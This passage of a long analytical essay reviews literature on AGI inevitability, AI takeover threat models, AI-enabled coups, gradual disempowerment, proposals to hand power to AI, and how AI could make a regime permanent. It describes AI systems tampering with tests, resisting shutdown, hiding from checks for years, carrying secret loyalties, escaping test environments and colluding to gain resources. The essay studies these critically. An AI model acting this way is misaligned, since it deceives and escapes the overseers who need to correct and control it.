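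In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that predictions of AGI have a similar effect. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies they expect to build the future, and governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies. Other kinds of AI, such as systems that can explain their decisions, then lack money and staff. In his words, the future "narrows to match the prediction". He also says each company justifies its speed by pointing to a competitor that might be less careful.

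O'Sullivan argues that these effects exist but doesn't measure them. He also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century, and that the date kept slipping. Belief alone was clearly not enough to produce it in the 1960s, and funders cut their support when results disappointed in the 1970s. Investors in 2026 have seen AI models write software and prove theorems, so they are responding to results as well as predictions.

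O'Sullivan thinks the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming. That is worth asking, but a prediction can be true even if a company profits from it.

### What people say about inevitability

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators often expressed three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies have to lead its development to protect American values.

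William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach presents such similarities as signs that senators adopted the industry's view. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the image from Dally's testimony. The image is a cliché, so both men may have picked it up elsewhere.

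Leach's best evidence is a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, and Blumenthal answered, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI down. But Blumenthal may have just been judging the chances of a pause correctly. He also hadn't given up on regulation. Less than two months later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence.

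Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's position. Its representatives describe AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict rules could make it stagnate. They could answer that someone will build AI in any case, but that strict rules might destroy America's lead. That answer is consistent, but it concedes that laws can affect who builds AI and how.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, but the study finds the same structure in both. Each writer presents AGI as the next stage of a long history, mentions the risks without changing that account, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable. Amodei predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan, although he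 says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets.

The study's main quotation from Amodei on inevitability is about something else. He wrote that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about politics, and AI comes in only as a way to get there faster. (Amodei does say elsewhere in the essay that the development of AI seems inevitable.)

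The study infers from the similarity of the essays that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way. Two essays are weak evidence for that. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, so the two men may write alike because they spent years in the same circles.

People who don't profit from AI can also sound fatalistic about it. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, examines texts from three rival camps, one each by MIRI, Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR criticises the AI industry for harming marginalised people, and Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as saying that AI will inevitably reinforce existing inequalities unless communities resist and research institutions change radically.

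The word "unless" makes this a warning rather than a statement of fate, as with MIRI. DAIR even treats the refusal to build a harmful system as a valid choice, which would make little sense if the system were bound to exist. Oldenburg and Papyshev are on firmer ground when they object that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one. A reader who can't imagine a worldwide halt, or a radical change in how institutions do research, may conclude that nothing can be done. (Some supporters of a handover, a deliberate transfer of authority from people to AI, sound resigned for similar reasons.)

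Oldenburg and Papyshev also see deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of the European Union and five countries, but they acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* makes no claim about whether readers believed the essays. Because all three studies examine what people said or wrote, they can show that claims of inevitability are common in the chosen texts, but not that those claims changed anyone's mind or any law. A senator who calls AI unstoppable may have got the idea from a lobbyist, reached it independently, or used it to justify a decision already made.

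An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI, tell one group that AGI is inevitable and another that it depends on decisions still to come, and compare their support for regulation. To study the race between companies, it would be more useful to ask people at one company how likely a rival would be to keep an agreement to wait.

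### Can a prophecy of doom prevent it?

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has proposed using belief in fate for the opposite purpose. In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Doomsaying"), he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't really believe it, and that they put off acting as long as it looks like one possibility among many. He therefore suggested that they treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that they are moved to prevent it.

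Dupuy likes to retell a story by the philosopher Günther Anders about Noah, whose neighbours have ignored his warnings of a flood. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is mourning them, because they will all die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy will not come true.

The obvious objection is that the carpenter doesn't believe in fate. The ark is useless if the flood is bound to kill everyone, and if the ark can save people, their deaths were never certain. Someone who fully accepted Dupuy's premise would therefore have no reason to act on it.

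Dupuy answers that the catastrophe should seem fated except for a small chance of escape. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks works because leaders see nuclear war as a destiny they must keep at a distance. But an outcome that people can still escape isn't fated. Dupuy's answer therefore amounts to a warning that disaster is very likely unless people act, and Noah could have given that warning without pretending that the future was fixed.

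Evidence from health campaigns also favours the ordinary warning. In 2000 the communication researchers Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about a hundred studies of messages that try to frighten people into healthier behaviour. The messages worked best when they also convinced people that they could do something effective about the danger. When they didn't, people were more likely to react defensively, for instance by denying it.

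In the race game, a warning of disaster could persuade rivals to wait, but calling the race inevitable could undo that. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5, so that racing is better whatever the other side does. A scientist then convinces both rivals that any race will cause a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 2, whoever starts it. The payoffs become 3 for racing alone, 0 for racing together and −2 for waiting alone. Waiting is now better for anyone who is more than two-thirds confident that the other side will wait. If the scientist adds that the race is bound to happen anyway, that confidence falls, and both sides again have a reason to race.

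## How could AGI take the future out of human hands?

If the race ends and somebody has AGI, people could still choose what to do with it, as long as they keep the power to choose. There are four main accounts of how they might lose that power. AI with goals of its own could seize it. A few people could seize it, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials they would otherwise need. Companies and governments could come to need people so little that they stop responding to them. Or people could hand power to AI on purpose, because they think it would rule better than they do.

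### AI with goals of its own

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, state the worry in a few lines. AI with superhuman abilities could use them to pursue any kind of goal. Some goals might require destroying humanity, and the destruction could be deliberate or accidental. For AI to take power in this way, five things have to happen:

1. AI becomes better than people at the things that win conflicts, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.
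2. It pursues goals over months or years, and these differ from the goals its developers intended.
3. More power would help it to achieve them.
4. Its developers don't notice, or they notice and carry on.
5. It gains control of so many computers, factories or weapons that people can't stop it.

Developers could give AI the wrong goals by accident because they don't write goals into modern AI systems. They reward behaviour during training, and a system can learn to earn the reward in a way they didn't intend. For example, a programming model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and developers who look only at the results can't tell which.

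Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, so an AI system with such a goal could seek both. It can't achieve much after somebody switches it off, so it could also resist shutdown without hating people, fearing death or feeling anything.

In 2026, testers caught several advanced AI models breaking rules or leaving the test environment to finish a task, though some newer models did so much less often. Models also became more likely to identify situations as possible tests, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

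Incidents also happened outside tests. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet before their July break-ins at other companies. They add that groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. The agents' search for resources fits the third step, but they were mostly trying to do well on tasks people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The incidents are better evidence that developers have poor control of their systems than that any system has a lasting plan to take over.

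An obvious objection is that AI depends on people. A system that turned on humanity tomorrow would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk and found that few addressed the infrastructure AI depends on or the people who might act against it.

The usual reply is that a capable system would wait. It could behave well for years while people built the robots and power stations it would need to do without them, and it could pay or persuade people to do whatever the robots couldn't. But waiting makes the fourth step harder, because the system has to stay hidden for longer. If each year's checks had an independent 30% chance of exposing it, it would have less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten years. This understates the risk, because a system that can fool one year's checks can probably fool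 the next year's as well.

Bareis and colleagues also criticize many papers for defining dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness. One paper assumes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The criticism of those papers is fair, but the five steps don't require AI to be aware of anything.

Their review is also a limited test of the argument. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, so it leaves out the recent incidents and the blogs and books that, as they acknowledge, dominate this debate. They recommend that researchers pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI fits into society now. That is good advice for anyone who worries about coups or slow replacement, since both depend on who owns AI systems and what those systems do.

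Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work could also backfire. If AI is going to fail sooner or later, measures that only postpone the failure make it happen when the system is more powerful. The argument depends on failure being inevitable, which nobody has shown. But it does give a reason to value small early failures, as long as people change what they are doing in response.

### A coup that needs few people

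In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Its members voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, found that they were able to vote partly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police were half-hearted.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of safeguard in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone who helps to train AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive as AI systems help to build their successors. The leaders of an AI project could also keep its best system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else has a comparable system.

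AI could make a plot safer for the plotters by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of refusing or telling someone about it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance that nobody does. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82%. The exact odds would differ in practice, because real plots can survive a few refusals and real people influence one another.

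For a coup of this kind to succeed, AI has to be able to do the work of the people it replaces, and institutions have to give it that work. The AI doesn't need goals of its own, but it has to obey the plotters even when their orders are illegal. And there can't be anyone with comparable AI who is ready to oppose them.

Sceptics can object that no sensible government would automate its army and civil service so completely, and that courts, rival companies and foreign allies would notice the attempt. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition gives governments a reason to automate quickly, before they have tested the systems properly. They add that a coup doesn't have to defeat the whole army. Past plotters have often succeeded with a few units in the capital, because everyone else waited to see who would win.

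The objection still has some force against openly replacing the army, because that would take years and a legislature could refuse to fund it. It is much weaker against secret loyalties in AI systems, because there would be little to notice until the day of the coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside experts to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the most powerful systems.

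They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. This is hard because the system would have to judge which orders are illegal, and in a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim to be acting legally. AI that always obeys is useful to a tyrant, but letting it refuse means relying on its judgement, which its developers can't be sure is good. People who worry mainly about disobedient AI and people who worry mainly about coups can therefore want opposite things from the same system.

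dw2 (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, argues that the few people who will control near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling AI itself. The two problems share one remedy, which is to let outsiders inspect what developers build.

### When institutions stop needing people

In the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control even if no AI is hostile or plots against them. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to run. They think AI could remove that need.

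Firms pay workers because they need their labour, and they make things workers want because workers have wages to spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. If AI doubles production but cuts total wages to 10 units, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Firms then have little reason to make anything for people who live on wages.

States rely on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rich countries raise roughly half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social insurance contributions, most of which come from people's work. A government that could live on taxes from a few AI companies, and that had automated its police, would need much less goodwill from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, whose rulers can pay for everything without asking much of the public. Norway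 is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Losing the need for taxpayers removes one reason for a government to listen to its citizens, but other reasons can last for a long time.

Culture has depended on people because songs, beliefs and arguments spread only if people repeat them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read, and read most of what anyone writes, this check on harmful beliefs weakens. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes small signs of such a change. At a talk, Zhou realised that the AI model Claude had written all the speaker's slides. A friend of his used Claude to set a speed record in a video game that he had never tried to play fast.

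People can usually use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can tax companies that harm them, and newspapers can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder because all three systems would depend less on people at about the same time. Companies that no longer employ many people would still lobby the government, and both companies and governments could use AI to shape what the public believes. As with the Skolt herders, decisions that were each sensible could together lead to a result nobody wanted.

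The account requires AI to become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including management. Firms and countries that keep people in charge have to lose out to those that don't. And people's formal rights, such as votes and shares, have to be too weak to protect them once they are no longer needed. The last condition is the least certain. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them well because they vote. But those governments also rely on workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and it isn't clear how well pensioners' votes would protect them if governments needed nobody's cooperation.

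*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* extends the argument to a world in which the early steps go well. It assumes that the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind, that defences stop the dangerous ones, and that the Earth gets special protection. It still concludes that ordinary people would probably die out, or have to give up much of their humanity, within 10 to 80 years. It argues that AI systems can copy and change themselves, and that some will try to spread as fast as possible and end up with most of the resources.

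The faster some systems grow relative to the rest, the less time there is to stop them. Suppose one system in a million doubles its resources every year while the rest grow by 10%. The fast growers would match all the others combined after about 23 years. If the fast growers grew by 20% a year instead, this would take about 159 years.

Kind and intelligent systems might foresee this and agree to prevent it. The essay accepts that this would work, but only if they agreed while they were still the strongest. If AI runs thousands of times faster than people, a one-year delay could give many generations of copies time to stop caring. A commenter on the essay replied that nobody can plan that far ahead. Someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen steamships, but not everything that followed, and a grand plan could have made things worse. This is a good reason to distrust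 detailed plans, but it doesn't show that going without a plan would work.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He agrees that accounts of gradual change are more realistic than those of a sudden takeover in that they take the economy, politics and culture seriously. But he thinks they describe a society that slides towards disaster without real opposition. In the work of Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change makes the next one worse. Jedlička points out that change can also provoke resistance that slows it. For example, job losses might lead to strikes, and strikes to a law against replacing workers.

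He lists other ways the path could change. Different countries could adopt AI at very different speeds. People could grow attached to AI systems, or turn against them because they resent losing their freedom. The expectation of superintelligence could cause social upheaval before any superintelligence exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

Public opinion in the United States gives his view some support. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Some conflict over AI therefore seems likely in the next thirty years.

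But conflict doesn't necessarily leave people in control. A rail strike works because the trains stop, so it would fail if they could run without the strikers. When the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in the 1810s, the British government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. A frightened government might also use AI to put down unrest, which would bring it closer to the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. And a country that slowed automation would still face rivals that didn't.

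Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is less likely than the gradual accounts suggest. His objection also makes timing more important than he says. If people's power to resist comes partly from their work, they can resist much more effectively before AI replaces them than afterwards. Neither side can work out from theory whether anger over data centres and jobs will come early enough, or whether it will produce laws or only protests.

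### Should people hand over power on purpose?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended voluntary handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh recounts, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as the rulers of the Earth even at great cost to humans. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible.

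He describes several possible arrangements, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes him to favour one called "God". People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Supporters often compare this to self-driving cars. Once the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense to drive less. If AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, they argue, then refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even wrong. The comparison breaks down in two places. A city can compare the accident records of thousands of cars, but nobody can compare thousands of worlds under AI rule. And a city can ban the cars again if they turn out badly, whereas a ruler with complete power decides for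 itself whether to give it up. (Whether anyone could later take that power back is a separate question.)

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, criticized the idea in November. She doubts that people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. She asks when most of humanity would get to consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards. She also can't see how people would stay useful to one another, so the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia to her.

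Alexander says only what he would prefer if people had satisfied themselves that the AI was aligned. Someone could agree with him and still think, as Teslo does, that people could never be satisfied of that. Her point about consent is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the AI were perfect. A supporter of AI rule could reply that the realistic alternative might be a human dictator or a war rather than democracy. That would make a handover the least bad option, but it wouldn't give anybody the right to choose it for everyone else.

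Many of the people Teslo met were resigned to a handover rather than enthusiastic about it. One man who builds AI at a big company told her that he didn't prefer permanent disempowerment but could see no other outcome "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". He still thought it much better than everyone dying. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at the companies. Her figure comes from conversations, not a survey, and it combines people who welcome a handover with people who only expect one.

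Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, makes much the same observation. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the force that directs society. He said people share this consensus because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The published lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adds that governments will probably make much of their AI policy in a rush from one urgent problem to the next. If so, a country could give up a lot of authority without debating it.

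### The dispute between the companies

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, for instance, he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

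Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, he argued that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also listed cases where people should slow or stop automation, including AI that builds the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

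Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Tom Brown, one of its founders, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who harshly criticizes the AI companies' plans, nevertheless finds in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejected the consensus that Ball describes.

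The remark about life-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction because it concerns particular tasks. A passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. In it, he imagines AI systems distributing resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He offered this as one possible future economy, with the AI's judgements perhaps derived from human values. On this evidence, some people at Anthropic expect or favour a handover, but it is much less clear that Amodei does.

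His distinction is useful, but it could gradually disappear. An AI system that recommends bail in one case is doing a task, but systems that decide on bail, assign hospital beds, set interest rates and draft most laws are doing much of the work of a government, even if each decision looks like a task. Whether people still govern then depends on whether they can understand the decisions, overrule them and take the work back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an interviewer he feared that within twenty years nobody might understand finance, politics or science any more.

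Leaders of rival companies spoke up for human control without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they used such phrases without substantially changing what they build. Each of these companies sells AI that does more and more work without supervision, and each benefits if the public fears a competitor instead. Their stated positions are similar, and none of the three leaders explains in detail how people would stay in charge of AI far more capable than humans.

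Mowshowitz makes this gap his main complaint: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). He opposes a handover, but he argues that every known alternative, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse.

Human control might be unstable. Suppose two countries each have a superintelligence. In one, ministers check every important decision, which takes a day. The other lets its AI act within seconds. In a crisis, the ministers would be under great pressure to stop checking. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Teslo that organisations that commit themselves to AI have done best for decades, so they end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

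The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed an alternative in which people would use monitoring and aligned AI to stay in control, and the aligned systems would keep far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. Barak thinks this would fail on the current path because AI is improving too fast, and he doesn't know a good way to limit the pace. Mowshowitz takes this as more evidence that nobody has a plan.

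He has shown that the alternatives suggested so far are weak, but he hasn't ruled out a better one. Few people worked seriously on the question before 2026. His preferred option, an agreement not to build superintelligence, could also be unstable. But people could still repair the agreement if it collapsed, which they might not be able to do once a superintelligence exists.

### Who decides, and where could people step in?

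| How people lose power | Who decides | Where people could step in |
|---|---|---|
| AI with its own goals takes over | Nobody chooses the result, but developers choose to build and release the system | In testing and early incidents, and later while AI still needs people for power and chips |
| A small group stages a coup | The plotters | When a state or company gives a few people sole command of its AI, and while soldiers and officials can still refuse |
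| Institutions stop needing people | Nobody, although millions of people make the separate choices | At any point, but with less and less leverage |
| People hand power over | Whoever controls the AI, with or without a public vote | Before the transfer, and afterwards only if people have kept a way to reverse it |

Some defences against one of these dangers make another worse. If a government put all advanced AI into a single guarded project, inspectors would have only one place to watch for systems with goals of their own, but the project's leaders would be well placed to stage a coup. Dividing AI among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, but it sustains the competition that pushes people out of jobs and decision-making. Someone who fears both outcomes may find it attractive to hand power to a single aligned AI, which could prevent coups and end the competition. That would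 work only if the AI were in fact aligned, and people would have given up their best means of correcting a mistake.

A few measures help in several cases at once. For example, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their research they have automated. Those reports could show that AI was designing its successors with little supervision, which matters whether the danger is misaligned goals, a secret loyalty or a handover inside one company that the public never hears about.

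Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow the race to superintelligence. He had in mind the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He added that the company heads don't want to hear this, because they are willing to slow down only if others do too.

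If Irving is right, a few people could buy time against hostile AI, coups and a hasty handover. They could do less about gradual disempowerment, because AI that already exists can replace many workers. Limiting that would require rules for millions of employers and customers. Governments have the strongest reason to make such rules while they still depend on people's work and taxes.

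## Could that outcome be made permanent?

Whoever took power in one of these ways would still have to keep it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, as the economist Bryan Caplan points out in extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005). Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or have just been unlucky. If they were just unlucky, a later dictator could learn from their mistakes.

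### Why have regimes ended?

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median military or one-man regime lasted only eight. In a typical year, about 2% of monarchies and 13% of military regimes fell.

More than half of the autocratic regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. The median unbroken period without democracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset. Anyone who calls an order permanent therefore has to specify whether the ruler, the ruling group or the absence of elections would last.

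*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) compares how more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds ended. The most common endings were coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided. Wars, foreign interventions and uprisings ended many others, and the natural death of a leader was the rarest ending. Regimes were more likely to fall when the economy was doing badly.

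But a regime can survive its leader's death and still change its policies. The Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but more reform-minded leaders succeeded both men, as Torigian notes in *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023). Deng Xiaoping, for example, let people in China resume relatively normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. Succession is therefore a serious problem for a regime trying to preserve its values as well as its power.

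### How low would the risk have to be?

Small yearly risks add up for a regime just as they do for an agreement not to build AGI. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years.

| Chance of ending each year | Lasts a century | Lasts a thousand years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none | Almost none |
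| 2% | 13% | 2 in a billion | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Almost none |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

The first row is close to the post-war record, because a regime with a 5% risk of ending each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime's yearly risk would have to be nearly 30,000 times lower than it has been for monarchies.

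A regime that faces the same risk of ending every year, however small, will eventually end. It has a real chance of lasting for ever only if that risk keeps falling, fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total. Halving the risk every ten years would be fast enough. If it started at 1% a year, the decades would add about 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, never more than 20% in total, and the regime would have about an 82% chance of never ending.

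In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how leaders of a world government who are secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty years to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

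Besides doubling the length of each period, the leaders have to become more likely to survive each successive one. If their chance of surviving each period stayed at 90%, they would have only a 17% chance of getting through the 17 periods it takes to pass a million years, and their odds would keep shrinking after that. If their chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved every period, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

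Regimes tend to be most fragile when young, as Djuve and colleagues note, so their risk of falling declines at first. But many of the monarchies in the post-war data were old, and monarchies as a group still fell at about 2% a year, so nothing in this record suggests that the risk declines towards zero.

A permanent order can also become likely over time, even if it is unlikely to arise in any given year. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that ordinary politics would give way to a permanent order, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be 63%. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. That comparison assumes that a permanent order is possible, which is the point in dispute.

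### How AGI could remove the causes one by one

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case that a permanent order is possible, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, but not that anyone is likely to do so. They assume the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and has AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

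Such an institution could avoid the problem of succession by storing its goals in an AI system that doesn't age. Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, but an AI system that had learned the founders' aims in detail could answer directly. The institution could load the original version of the system again centuries later. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

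Longer life for human dictators would matter much less, because most lose power for reasons other than aging. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Computers can also keep copies accurate for a very long time. Suppose each copy of one digit has a 1% chance of being wrong when a machine checks it. If the machine goes by the majority of three copies, the chance of error falls to 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is about 4 in 10 billion. The machine can then correct the bad copies and start again. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also need copies in many places.

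If AI systems that shared the institution's goal did the work of soldiers, officials and workers, coups and strikes would no longer threaten it. Open rebellion would then be the main threat from inside, and the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power equal to a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the surveillance would cost about 6% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space.

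Changing conditions are harder to rule out. New technologies have often upset old powers, but this would stop if people and machines had already invented everything important, or if the institution banned further research. Natural disasters would remain a threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or civilisation. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years would be only 37%. But they argue that the worst of these disasters kill mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and ruins crops, so machines with nuclear power and spare parts all over the world could keep running.

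The least certain step is giving AI the intended goal. The AI agents that broke out of tests and into other companies' systems in 2026 show that developers can't yet do this reliably, even for a task that takes a few days. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would have an easier problem than companies do now, because it wouldn't need superintelligence, could take as long as it liked, and could forbid everyone else from building anything better. If nobody solves the problem, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge instead of people. But that AI might not be able to align its own successors either, in which case it would have to stay as it was or risk losing control to them.

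Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it is still an argument about machines that nobody has built. It expresses confidence about storing goals and suppressing rivals, but less confidence about having identified every way in which goals could drift.

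### A world without an outside

A government with complete loyalty at home can still fall to a stronger neighbour, so permanence is easiest to imagine in a world with only one power at the top. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

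Bostrom also describes how other countries limit the damage when one country goes bad. They may overtake or invade it. Its people can move abroad, foreign inventions can reach it, and its reformers can point to better countries as examples. A bad singleton would have no other countries to limit it in these ways, so he thought it might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent internal challenges.

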